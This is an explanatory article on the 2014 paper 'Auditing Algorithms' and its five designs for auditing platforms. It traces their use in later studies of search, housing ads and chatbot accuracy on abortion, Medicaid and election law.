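# "Auditing Algorithms" (2014): Christian Sandvig and co-authors' five audit designs, and the work that followed at Michigan's ESC center

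## What problem did the 2014 paper set out to solve?

*Auditing Algorithms* (2014) is a conference paper by Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort on how outsiders can find out whether an internet platform discriminates. A platform here is an online service, such as a search engine or a job site, whose software decides what each user sees. The authors proposed testing that software much as social scientists had long tested landlords and employers, by approaching it many times under controlled conditions and comparing the responses. They called such a test an algorithm audit and sketched five designs for it.

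They presented the paper in Seattle on May 22, 2014, at a session called "Data and Discrimination" before the annual meeting of the International Communication Association. Sandvig taught communication and information at the University of Michigan. His three co-authors worked at the University of Illinois: Hamilton as an artist and historian of digital media, Karahalios as a computer scientist, and Langbort as a game theorist in aerospace engineering. The paper predates Michigan's Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing (ESC), which opened in January 2020 and where Sandvig continued this work.

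### SABRE and "Crandall's complaint"

The paper opens with an example from the airline business. In 1951, American Airlines staff reserved seats by sticking pins into charts, and a booking could take up to three hours. That year the airline began working with IBM on keeping track of seats. Their computer system, SABRE, went into service in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use a special terminal to book seats on most airlines within minutes.

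So American ran the list on which its competitors' flights appeared. Its employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight shown, even when a better one appeared lower down. A group inside the company, practicing what was called "screen science", looked for ranking criteria, such as particular connecting points, that could favor American's flights without naming any airline. The manipulation became cruder with time, and agents and rivals began to see American flights at the top that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, and the Justice Department opened antitrust investigations. According to the case study *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, any airline that owned such a system could list itself first or charge other airlines for a good position.

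Robert Crandall, American's president, did not deny the bias. He testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". Sandvig and colleagues write that he was testifying before Congress, but HASTAC's review of *Auditing AI* (2026), a book that Sandvig and Karahalios co-wrote, gives the venue as the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1983. The 2014 paper calls his attitude "Crandall's complaint": why would anyone build and run an expensive algorithm without tilting it in their own favor? The paper's argument does not depend on Crandall being typical, because Sandvig and colleagues wanted to know how the public can find out what an algorithm does, whatever its owner's motives.

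The public got one such means in 1984, when the Board required every reservation system to give any person, on request, its criteria for ordering flights, the weight of each criterion, and the programmers' specifications for the algorithm. The paper cites this rule to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but it is in title 14, section 255.4(b)(3). The text in the Department of Transportation's *Display of information* (2012), a late printing of the rule, also forbids systems to use any factor relating to an airline's identity when they order flights, so anyone who asked for the criteria could check them against that ban.

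The rule against display bias had expired ten years before the paper appeared. "Auditing Algorithms" calls the airline industry of the SABRE case "then-regulated" but doesn't explain how the regulation ended. In *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), the Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, let most of them lapse that January. Its main reason was that US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems. Airlines were also selling more and more tickets through their own websites. The department still thought the systems might sell favorable placement, and it kept the rules on display bias until July 31 to give the industry time to prepare.

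The paper's main precedent for forcing disclosure of an algorithm lasted twenty years. A weaker rule followed in 2016 and was still in force in July 2026. Under the eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a flight search tool may favor an airline if a notice at the top of the results discloses it. Nobody has to publish ranking criteria, and airlines don't have to let anyone scrape (automatically copy) their sites.

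### The audit study

Sandvig and his co-authors wanted a method that does not depend on disclosure, so they turned to the audit study, a field experiment that measures discrimination by sending real decision-makers applicants who are alike in all but one trait. In the standard version, researchers write résumés that show equal education and experience, randomly assign the name "Emily" to some and "Lakisha" to others, send them to real employers and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent gap in replies between the two names across many employers cannot come from the quality of the applicants.

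In the best-known study of this kind, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later survey that Sandvig and Karahalios co-wrote and that shares its main title with the 2014 paper. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) reports the same result as Black applicants being about 50% less likely to get a callback. This overstates the gap, because 50% more callbacks for one group means a third fewer for the other.

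Researchers can run an audit study by sending letters or by hiring testers who apply for the job, the apartment or the mortgage in person. With testers, researchers can study decisions that people make face to face, but no two testers differ in race alone, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Letters avoid both problems but reveal less about how applicants are treated. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 hiring audits in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although a good deal of further discrimination happens after the callback.

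Sandvig and colleagues emphasize that these studies are simple. Researchers assign by coin toss and often report simple percentages, because the results may end up in court and have to be clear enough that "even a lawyer or judge can understand them". But researchers have long argued over which percentage to report, as Turner and James (2015) describe in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*. Suppose the white tester does better in 40% of paired visits and the minority tester in 25%. The gross measure of discrimination is 40%, and the net measure is the difference, 15%. Around 2000, researchers working for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sent a third tester, of the same race as one of the first two, to some of the same agents. Testers of the same race were also treated differently, often enough to suggest that most or all of the visits favoring the minority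 tester were due to chance. Most researchers now think that the gross measure overstates systematic discrimination.

The age of the audit method depends on what one counts as an audit. "Auditing Algorithms" credits the method to economists in HUD's research unit in the 1970s. Danaé Metaxa, who led the 2021 survey, dates audit studies to the 1960s and the civil rights movement in an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Turner and James, writing in HUD's own journal, trace them to community groups that sent out matched pairs of home-seekers in the 1950s. They say the method spread in the 1960s and was first used nationally in 1977, in a study with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. The 2014 paper's date therefore fits the large government study but leaves out the activists who had already developed the technique. Vecchione and colleagues think the omission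 matters because the early audits were joint projects with the people who suffered the discrimination, and some groups later met with the businesses they had tested.

Audit studies also break the usual rules of research ethics, as Sandvig and his co-authors openly acknowledge. The people being tested do not consent, because an employer who knows about the test will behave differently. Researchers waste the time of honest landlords as well as dishonest ones, often without telling them afterwards. The researchers also aim to show that some of these unwitting participants are behaving immorally or even illegally. The defense rests on the Belmont Report, the basic American statement of ethics for research on people, under which researchers weigh risks against benefits. By that standard, evidence of serious discrimination can justify some deception and some wasted time.

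Not every study justifies deceiving its subjects, and Sandvig and his co-authors illustrate the limit with a case from 2001. A Columbia business school professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued for libel and emotional distress. Sandvig and his co-authors concede that the study may not have been an audit, since press reports mentioned no random assignment. But it used the same kind of lie as an audit, to gain knowledge that few people would think justified it.

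### Why a platform is not a housing market

Researchers in the early housing studies tested a sample of landlords to estimate how common discrimination was across a market, so no particular landlord mattered. By the 2014 paper's figures, Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries. Estimating discrimination across the market makes little sense there, because a study of "all search engines" is a study of Google. An algorithm audit therefore has a named target, and Sandvig and colleagues thought it closer to investigative reporting or a prosecution than to a survey.

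The housing field had kept two kinds of testing separate. Turner and James distinguish research testing, which estimates a general pattern, from enforcement testing, which builds a case against one landlord. The contracts for recent HUD studies even bar anyone from using results about a specific housing provider as evidence in court. An algorithm auditor needs the statistics of research testing but also accuses a particular party, as an enforcement tester does.

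Sandvig and his co-authors expected those accused to mount "organized and powerful corporate opposition". Housing testers had met resistance too, but the law supported them. Congress had given every person a right to truthful information about available housing, and in 1982 the Supreme Court rejected the complaint that testers placed an improper burden on agents. Sandvig and his co-authors found that the law tended to work against tests done by computer, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US statute against unauthorized access, could make the same sort of deception a crime. They found this perverse, because a fake application takes up a few minutes of an honest landlord's time, while the extra traffic would hardly affect a large platform.

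Applying for an apartment works much the same everywhere, but Netflix and YouTube each have their own sign-up process and interface for outside programs, so auditors have to build new software for each platform. Platforms also personalize what they show, so the same page may never appear twice. An investigator who looks only at her own screen learns only what the system shows her.

### Lawful behavior and single observations

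Sandvig and his co-authors thought auditors should look for more than illegal discrimination, and their main example is the "reply girls" of 2012. At the time, YouTube let people mark a video as a response to another, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend the response to viewers of the original. A group of women used pictures of their own cleavage as preview images for their videos and marked the videos as responses to popular topical videos. They earned a share of the advertising money when people watched.

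Nobody broke a law, and YouTube's engineers had not intended this result. Some viewers complained loudly, though others were presumably happy to click on the videos. But topical clips are often about news and politics, so if the tactic spread far enough, YouTube would respond to people's interest in politics by showing them breasts. Sandvig and his co-authors suggest that such a system could produce misogyny and depress political participation. They also admit in a footnote that no one had studied the effects and that they were extrapolating. The example makes a fair case that lawful conduct can deserve study, but it is not evidence that this conduct did harm.

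The example also shows why a single observation isn't enough. A reply girl might turn up in one person's recommendations for many reasons, and only a widespread pattern would be a problem. Metaxa and colleagues recount how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google in 2012 and found an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record, and a search for her colleague's name brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company. Two searches couldn't establish a pattern, so she collected the advertisements for more than 2,000 names and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name was typically Black. Her data didn't identify the cause. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or Google's software might have learned which wording drew more clicks.

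### Who was first?

Sweeney published that study in 2013, a year before the Seattle paper, so it is hard to credit the paper with inventing the practice. On its *Projects* page, Christian Sandvig's lab makes the narrower claim that it coined the phrase "algorithm auditing". The lab's own web page is weak evidence that it was first, but the titles of the best-known earlier studies fit the claim, since they refer to detecting or measuring discrimination and not to audits.

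Algorithm auditing is older than the 2014 paper. Benjamin Edelman, whom "Auditing Algorithms" cites, found in 2010 that Google always put its own health service first for health-related keywords, although the company had publicly denied hard-coding such preferences. According to an online *list of algorithm audits*, Mikians and colleagues looked for price discrimination with sock puppets (programs posing as users) in 2012 and with crowdsourcing in 2013, and Sweeney's study used scraping. Researchers had therefore used three of the paper's five designs before the paper named them. In 2021, Metaxa and colleagues, including Sandvig and Karahalios, counted Sweeney's study as an algorithm audit and spoke of two decades of such work. In a 2026 interview, Metaxa gave an even earlier example, the rival airlines that compiled data on SABRE's search results.

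The four authors added a name, a set of designs to choose among, and a link to a respected tradition of civil rights research. Matias (2014) reported in *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?* that when three of them presented the idea at Harvard in July 2014, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie wondered whether the audit metaphor was tricky, since the classic audit resembles only the sock puppet design. Sandvig agreed that the metaphor was imperfect, but said it gave researchers a way to start on the questions Sweeney had raised. The four authors also concede in the paper that calling some of the designs audits is "to stretch a point". Vecchione and colleagues found that by 2021 people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including studies that involved no experiment and had nothing to do with discrimination.

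## What are the five audit designs, and what can each one show?

Sandvig and colleagues drew each of their five designs as a small diagram of a platform, its users and a researcher. The diagrams differ in what connects the researcher to the platform: a copy of its code, a survey of its users, a script, a set of fake users or a crowd of recruited ones. That connection largely determines what the researcher can conclude. Sandvig and colleagues called the designs "idealized" and said others were possible, but Head and Metaxa still teach the same five in *AI Auditing*, the slides for a 2026 university course.

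### Code audit

In a code audit, the researcher obtains a copy of the algorithm and reads it, without sending anything to the platform. The 1984 airline rule allowed something similar by letting anyone request the criteria used to rank flights. If the code contains a rule that favors the platform's owner, the researcher can identify the line where it appears.

Auditors would have trouble getting the code, because platforms treat their algorithms as trade secrets. A company with an illegal algorithm has the most reason to hide it, so somebody would have to compel disclosure. Publishing the code could also help spammers, who constantly look for ways to game ranking systems. Sandvig and his co-authors thought this could conceivably do more damage than the discrimination an auditor hoped to find. Reddit, where users vote posts up or down, had published its code but withheld a part known as "vote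 fuzzing" so that automated accounts couldn't exploit it.

The law professor Frank Pasquale had proposed a way around this in 2010. Trusted experts would examine the code in confidence, perhaps in a reading room, and the public would never see it. Sandvig and his co-authors called the proposal noble. Inspections would become routine, and a company might expect them without knowing what the inspectors were looking for, whereas a subpoena reveals what investigators want.

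They still concluded that the approach was unlikely to work, because they doubted that anyone can find discrimination just by reading code. Teams of engineers write these systems, and none of them will have written a line telling the computer to discriminate if the user isn't white. The harm may also come from the code and the data together. A hiring program might rank applicants by unbroken years of work without mentioning sex, but its effect on women would depend on the applicants' work histories. When a formula has many variables, an auditor can hardly predict the result without putting in actual values, which means studying outputs instead of just reading code.

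The paper's evidence for this is a dispute over Reddit's published ranking code in December 2013. A programmer, Ian Greenleaf Young, pointed out that a new post with two votes against it would rank below a year-old post with two votes for it. Among posts with negative totals, the oldest came first. Jonathan Rochkind, a systems librarian, called it a significant typo. According to Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed*, a commenter who appeared to be a Reddit administrator replied that this made no difference because the pages that used the ranking wouldn't display posts with negative scores. But Young had also tested the ranking on live posts in quiet sections of the site. International Business Times reported that an early vote against a post removed it from the section's front page, and it never recovered even after he withdrew the vote.

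The commenter accepted that the formula behaved oddly below zero but disputed whether users would ever notice, so Sandvig and his co-authors aren't quite right to describe the programmers as divided about what exactly the code does. If anything, this helps the paper's case, because whether users would notice depended on which pages used the formula and how many votes posts received there, and Young had to run a test to find out. But he knew what to test because he had read the code, so a code audit may be a good way to decide where to look for harm even if it is a poor way to prove it.

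### Noninvasive user audit

Here the researcher deals only with users. She asks them what the platform showed them, or they agree to share their searches and the results. The platform receives nothing except ordinary use, so it has little ground to complain that she broke its terms of service. (The authors left out the option of surveying the platforms themselves, since a company that breaks the law is unlikely to report itself.)

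The researcher controls none of the conditions. She may find that poorer users get worse search results, but poorer users may also search for different things or use older phones, and she can't hold those differences constant. She also needs enough people from every group she wants to study, because she can learn little about how the platform treats Black users from a sample that includes few of them. Recruiting a sample that is diverse in both race and income could make this design cost far more than the others.

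Sandvig and his co-authors worried most about self-report, because people forget things and don't always answer truthfully. "Auditing Algorithms" cites error rates as high as 50% in surveys where researchers could compare what people said with what they had done. For instance, many people who didn't vote say that they did. Sandvig and his co-authors suspected that people would also misreport how many Facebook friends they have. Users also can't report an advertisement that the platform never showed them.

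Screenshots, saved pages or a browser extension would remove the need to rely on users' memory, and Sandvig and his co-authors thought automatic collection might make the design workable on a large scale. It would not give the researcher control over conditions, and it might make recruitment harder. The authors warned that people hesitate to share information about their health, money or race, and software that records a screen captures more of this than a questionnaire does.

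### Scraping audit

In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests and saves the answers. The paper's diagram shows arrows in both directions between researcher and platform, because even a request is a small intervention. It also places the researcher apart from the users, because no user behaves like the script.

The paper's example is a count of the film categories on Netflix. In *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul*, Madrigal (2014) writes that a friend noticed the categories' web addresses were numbered in sequence. The first led to "African-American Crime Documentaries" and number 10,000 to "Japanese Horror Movies From The 1960s". Madrigal wrote a script that went through the addresses and copied each name. It ran for more than 20 hours and found 76,897 categories.

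Madrigal's script requested every address in order, with no random assignment, and gave him an inventory. An inventory can contain patterns that nobody can explain. Raymond Burr, the star of *Perry Mason*, had the most categories to his name of any actor, which baffled even Todd Yellin, the Netflix executive who created the system.

Scraping is badly suited to showing how a platform treats different people, because a bare request comes without a user's sex, income or browsing history. A researcher can still vary the requests, as Latanya Sweeney did with names, and learn that the answers differ. Sandvig and his co-authors recommended scraping for information that is already public on the web.

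They considered even that legally dangerous, because terms of service often forbid automatic downloading of public pages. A lawyer had recently advised one of the four that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), although computer scientists did it all the time. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must obey a platform's terms, so researchers who scraped a site might have trouble publishing their results. Netflix apparently didn't object to Madrigal's count, perhaps because it was free publicity.

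### Sock puppet audit

In a sock puppet audit, computer programs take the place of human testers. The researcher creates accounts that are alike except for one trait, sends each through the same steps and records what the platform shows it. Two programs, unlike two people, can differ in only one trait, and because the researcher assigns that trait, she can attribute a consistent difference in the results to it. Puppets can also reach pages that require a login, and they can take on traits that real people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as being poor or HIV-positive.

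Human testers could do the same job, and Sandvig and his co-authors note that many of the legal problems would then disappear. But they doubt that a few research assistants could run enough tests, especially when nobody knows yet which trait matters. Testing every combination of just five yes-or-no traits would require 32 kinds of user.

Auditors get this control by deceiving the platform, since each puppet feeds it false data. Many platforms adjust what they show according to what users do, so enough puppets clicking on the same things could change the recommendations the auditor wants to measure, both for the puppets and for real users. Sandvig and his co-authors left open how much false data an auditor needs to detect a bias and how much would disturb the system. They guessed that the big platforms are large enough for the false data not to matter. That seems safer to assume of a search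 engine than of a small job site, where a few hundred new accounts might be a noticeable share of a day's visitors.

Sandvig and his co-authors concluded that legal trouble would make the design unworkable in very many important situations. A company with nothing to hide might agree to such an audit to win trust, but an auditor who needs permission can't choose her targets freely.

### Crowdsourced audit

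The design that Sandvig and his co-authors considered "the most useful and promising" uses recruited people instead of programs. The researcher tells each person what to do on the platform and collects the results. In the simplest version, she might use a marketplace for small online tasks, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to pay people around the world a little money to run the same searches and save what they see. This varies the location without anyone lying. Richard Rogers had already used a similar method to search Google for "human rights" from different countries, though he used the results as a guide to how countries understand human rights.

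Sandvig and his co-authors preferred people to programs largely because of the law. A real person who uses a site open to everyone is unlikely to violate the CFAA or the terms of service, even if someone else has told her what to type. They thought it absurd that researchers could pay people to follow instructions like a program but might not be allowed to use a program that imitates a user. As far as they could tell, though, this was the law in 2014.

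According to the paper, the crowdsourced design differs from the sock puppet design only in that its testers are human, but this understates the difference. A researcher can randomly assign search terms to people, but she can't assign their sex or the browsing history behind their existing accounts. If they use those accounts, she sees what the platform shows to real people but loses the control that made sock puppets valuable. If they open new accounts with traits she has assigned, she regains much of that control but feeds the platform false data, as she would with sock puppets.

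Paying a crowd is expensive, so Sandvig and his co-authors also imagined a "collaborative audit" in which volunteers act as secret shoppers. Their example of an early form is BiddingForTravel, a website for customers of the travel company Priceline. *Setting Prices on Priceline* describes the company's name-your-own-price format, in which customers bid for a service without choosing who provides it. NerdWallet notes that Priceline has since retired the format. Members of BiddingForTravel reported what they had bid for a hotel room and whether they got it, and used the pooled reports to work out how to bid. Some came to believe that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was probably false.

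This is weak evidence for the design. Nobody instructed the members, who bid on their own trips and reported the outcome from memory or notes. That makes the site more like a noninvasive user audit, with the weaknesses of self-report. People who trade bidding tips also presumably bid lower than most customers, so their average could differ from Priceline's even if Priceline's was accurate. "Auditing Algorithms" does call the site informal and says a more systematic approach would make its conclusions more valid. Sandvig and his co-authors hoped for similar networks of volunteers in other fields, such as patients or credit card users, working with researchers or nonprofit groups.

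### An invented example

In a made-up example, a researcher wants to know whether a job site shows high-salary advertisements to women less often than to men. She creates 200 sock puppets with identical histories, randomly sets 100 to female and 100 to male, and has each load the same page. Thirty of the female puppets and 45 of the male ones see a high-salary advertisement.

The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one audit to the next, is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 6.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2 to 28 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be tiny or nearly twice what she observed.

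That calculation treats the 200 puppets as independent. Suppose she ran them in 20 batches of ten, each batch all female or all male, with one computer and one time slot per batch. An advertiser's daily budget might run out just before a female batch begins, and all ten puppets would then miss the advertisement for a reason unrelated to gender. When puppets in a batch tend to get the same result, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between the results of two puppets in the same batch. With ten puppets per batch and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the interval widens to about −3 to 33 points, which includes zero. If all the puppets in a batch always got the same result, the 200 puppets would provide no more information than 20 independent ones.

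She can prevent much of this by randomly mixing male and female puppets within each batch and comparing them there. But the puppets may still compete with each other. If the advertiser has paid for a limited number of displays, each one shown to a male puppet leaves one fewer for the female puppets, so the gap will look larger than it would between two users who weren't competing for the same displays.

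Now suppose that she runs a noninvasive user audit instead, in which 100 women and 100 men share what the site showed them on their own accounts. Again 30 women and 45 men saw a high-salary advertisement, but she can no longer say that gender caused the gap. The site might ignore gender and show the advertisement to 70% of people who have searched for senior jobs and to 20% of everyone else. If 20 of the women and 50 of the men have made such a search, then on average 30 women and 45 men will see it. She could compare only people with similar searches, but other differences she hasn't thought of might still explain the gap. She does learn what real users saw, which she could not have learned from the puppets, and it may well be unfair that the women in her sample saw fewer of these advertisements.

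The puppet experiment can show that the gender setting matters, but not why. The cause might be the site's own ranking or an advertiser who asked for men. A code audit might show whether advertisers can make that request and where gender enters the ranking, though she would need the site's data to learn how large the effect is. She could scrape the public listings to find out how many high-salary jobs the site carries and in which fields, and so choose a sensible cutoff for "high". In a crowdsourced audit, she could have women and men in many cities run the same search at the same hour. This would remove differences in what they search for, but not in their past activity. She could also toss a coin to decide which testers register a new account as female, which would make the audit an experiment with people in place of puppets.

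Sandvig and colleagues did not score the designs on a common scale, but their arguments suggest roughly this comparison:

| Design | Control over conditions | Realism | Access needed | Legal risk as seen in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | None over the live system; full control if the auditor can run the code on chosen data | Low without the platform's real data | The code, from a willing or compelled owner | Low once the owner discloses the code |
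| Noninvasive user audit | None | High if software records what users see; doubtful if they report from memory | A diverse sample of willing users | Low |
| Scraping audit | Over the requests, but not over users' traits | Low for personalized pages; good for public listings | Public pages or an interface for outside programs | High: terms of service and the CFAA |
| Sock puppet audit | High, with random assignment of traits | Moderate: real platform, artificial users | Accounts that pass as real | High: as for scraping, and the platform may claim harm from false data |
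| Crowdsourced audit | Over the tasks; over traits only if testers assume them | High when testers use their own accounts | Money or volunteers | Low, though false data remains an ethical problem if testers pose as others |

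## How have the designs fared in real audits?

### Borrowed accounts

Karahalios, Hamilton and Sandvig tried the idea on Facebook's news feed with a program called FeedVis. It showed each participant every post by their friends next to the posts Facebook's software had picked for them. Motahhare Eslami, who led the study, published the results with them and others in 2015. Of the 40 participants, 25 hadn't known that Facebook filtered the feed. Participants often blamed a missing post on the friend, who they thought had chosen to exclude them. The 25 were surprised and angry at first, but by the end most participants were satisfied with Facebook's selection.

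FeedVis comes closest to a noninvasive user audit, but it didn't rely on users' memories because the program retrieved both lists itself. To do that, it needed Facebook to let outside software read them. Eslami and her colleagues could see which posts were missing but not why, and 40 people were too few to compare how Facebook treated different groups.

Ronald Robertson and colleagues used real people's accounts to test whether Google gives people political results that match their views, a common fear. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), they recruited 187 people to fill in a survey and install a browser extension that saved search results from their own computers. This let the researchers compare results from a normal window, where Google recognized the user, with results from a private one. *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Jack Bandy's 2021 review of 62 algorithm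 audits, describes the differences as negligible or statistically insignificant.

This comparison gives the researchers some of the control that crowdsourced audits usually lack. They couldn't assign anyone a browsing history, but they could run a search on the same computer with and without the user's history. They also found that Google's ranking moved the average political lean of a results page slightly to the right. They scored each website's lean by which party's voters shared it on Twitter, so an unusually conservative article on a site popular with Democrats would still count as left-leaning.

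Other audits suggest that the effect of personalization depends on what people search for. Bandy cites a 2013 study in which Google personalized 11.7% of results on average, and more for some topics, including politics. Courtois and colleagues found no substantial personalization among 350 Dutch-speaking users on 27 social and political queries. But in a New Zealand study, 30 people rated results for searches that public officials might make at work, and personalization seemed to have removed up to 20% of the relevant results.

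### Training a sock puppet

In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020), Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, including Sandvig and Karahalios, applied the audit method to housing, where it began. They used sock puppets to audit both the housing advertisements that users see and the order in which major property sites list their recommendations. Puppets posing as white users saw more housing advertisements, and those posing as Black users saw more advertisements for rent-to-own programs, which Bandy calls predatory. The recommendations differed by the puppet's gender.

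Asplund and colleagues had to train each puppet, because a researcher usually can't just select a puppet's race. They built up an online profile associated with a demographic group or a combination of groups, then verified it. Without that check, a finding of equal treatment would mean little, because the sites might not have classified the puppet as a member of the group.

Training the puppets also changes what the experiment can show. In the invented job-site audit, the researcher set one field to male or female at random. Here the puppets differ in a whole profile, and any part of it might trigger an advertisement. The housing team was looking for indirect discrimination, meaning a correlation between what a site serves and a user's protected traits, even if the site has no record of those traits and doesn't use them. Varying the whole profile suits that aim, but it can't show whether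 an advertiser asked to exclude Black users. A profile typical of a group may also differ from those of many of its members.

In 2015, Datta and colleagues ran a more direct test by setting their puppets' gender on Google's settings page. The simulated men were more likely than the simulated women to see ads for high-paying jobs. The researchers also gave some puppets a browsing history related to substance abuse. Google showed those puppets different ads but didn't mention the topic on the settings page, where it told users what it had inferred about them.

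### Which designs did researchers choose?

Sandvig and his co-authors expected crowdsourcing to be the most promising design and the law to hold back scraping and sock puppets. Bandy's review, in which he sorted 62 academic audits by method and by the main problem they studied, allows a rough test. "Distortion" covers media that misrepresent reality, such as one-sided search results. The rows add up to 65 because three audits used two methods.

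| Method | All audits | Discrimination | Distortion | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | 30 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Sock puppets | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Code audit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrier puppets | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The paper's forecast about crowdsourcing did poorly. Researchers used scraping in almost half of the audits, and crowdsourcing came second, only slightly ahead of sock puppets. Only two of the 21 audits of discrimination, the paper's central concern, used crowdsourcing, and both studied prices.

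Scraping proved more useful for studying discrimination than the paper suggested, because race or sex often shows in the request, as with Sweeney's names, or in the results. For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted photographs of faces to commercial classifiers. Other researchers compared the rankings of men and women on job sites.

The law may still have discouraged some audits. Bandy counted 30 audits of Google but only eight of Facebook, three of Twitter and one of LinkedIn. He suspects this is partly because scraping social media is legally difficult. His count also leaves out any audits that researchers abandoned on a lawyer's advice.

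Bandy took his definitions of the methods from the 2014 paper but dropped the noninvasive user audit. He also excluded studies of how people perceive an algorithm, which would rule out much of FeedVis. Some studies that he filed under crowdsourcing look like noninvasive user audits. In one, researchers asked users of Facebook, Google and other companies to review the interests listed in their advertising profiles, and the users rated only 27% of them as strongly relevant. If such studies belong under user audits instead, crowdsourcing fell even further short of the forecast.

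He added the "carrier puppet", a sock puppet whose actions may carry over to real users. Lambrecht and Tucker, for example, showed real Facebook users advertisements for careers in science and technology. They didn't target either sex, but fewer women than men saw the advertisements. *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), a review of 128 audits, renamed the method "repurposing", since no puppet is involved when researchers use a platform's ordinary functions. The review also stopped separating scraping from sock puppets, because researchers were by then automating browsers even for simple scraping. It instead distinguished studies by whether they modeled a particular kind of user.

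Neither review can show how much the 2014 paper influenced the field, because both found studies partly by searching for papers that cited it. Bandy's search also included papers that cited two other well-known works or used certain phrases. It returned 506 records, and he added 36 studies from other sources, many of them published by 2015. The later review reused and extended his search.

### A narrower definition and a longer procedure

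In their 2021 survey, Metaxa, Sandvig, Karahalios and others defined an algorithm audit as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" to draw conclusions about its workings and possible effects. Taken literally, this definition excludes two of the original five designs, because neither reading code nor asking users what they saw involves querying the algorithm. It also drops the requirement for random assignment, so it covers the scraping studies that researchers had mostly been producing.

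While the 2014 paper offered a choice of designs, the survey guides a researcher through a project, with search engines as the running example. She considers the legal and ethical risks, picks a topic and an algorithm, and decides when and how often to collect data, since results may change within hours. She then has to measure personalization and record how the page presents its results before she analyzes the data and publishes. Much of this advice addresses problems that barely arose in housing audits, where landlords don't usually change their criteria overnight without telling anyone.

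### Questions for chatbots

Metaxa's group has since audited what chatbots tell people about abortion law. In a study presented at a 2026 conference on fairness in computing, the researchers compiled the laws of all 50 states, including limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions for sexual assault, and compared thousands of chatbot answers with them. According to Penn Engineering, average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and was much lower in states with more restrictions. The group estimated that over 1.3 million pregnant people could be getting wrong information at any given time. That estimate depends on how many of them ask a chatbot, which accuracy scores don't measure.

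A pilot for this project produced the opposite pattern. In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash six questions inspired by Reddit posts. They asked about Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey and ran each question three times. On yes-or-no questions, the chatbots did best for Alabama, which bans abortion, and worst for New Jersey, which has no such restrictions. In a longer answer, ChatGPT invented a 24-hour waiting period for New Jersey.

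Three states are too few to establish a pattern, and the wording of the questions may also explain the reversal. All the yes-or-no questions in the pilot asked whether a person had to wait or faced restrictions, so the right answer tended to be yes in Alabama and no in New Jersey. A chatbot inclined to say yes would do better on Alabama. If the larger study mostly asked whether an abortion was allowed, such a chatbot would do better on Vermont than on North Dakota. An auditor can check this by asking both whether an abortion is restricted and whether it is allowed.

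The scores also reflect choices Encarnación and Metaxa made. They told the chatbots to answer only yes or no, but included a question about a surgical procedure that doctors also perform for reasons other than abortion. When the answer depended on the reason, they marked every response except a refusal as wrong. Of the longer answers, they judged 34% incorrect and 45% incomplete. They rated only 19% as consistent across runs, partly because they counted a change in cited sources as an inconsistency even when the content was similar.

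The pilot fits scraping best of the five designs, although the researchers typed the questions by hand. They varied the state named in the question, much as Sweeney varied names. They also used private browser windows and deleted earlier chats so that nothing about a user would affect the answers. These precautions make the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since a chatbot may have stored a good deal of information about a regular user. To study how that information affects answers, researchers would need sock puppets with a history or volunteers willing to share their conversations.

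Other auditors have tried to learn more from the errors. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested Claude and GPT on the income limits that states set for public health coverage. The models were right in 48–68% of responses about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21–28% of those about parents, where they often gave an earlier year's figure. In 12.7% of Claude's responses and 19.9% of GPT's, the wrong figure belonged to another state. For example, GPT gave New York's 405% for infants in New Mexico. Because such matches could be coincidences, the researchers recounted them under stricter rules. One rule discounted any number that also appeared elsewhere in the correct state's data.

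An audit's error rate depends on which questions it asks. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) collected 2,400 answers about elections from six models, 400 from each. It covered ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Those states are a sensible place to look for mistakes, but a poor basis for estimating how often chatbots are wrong about elections in general.

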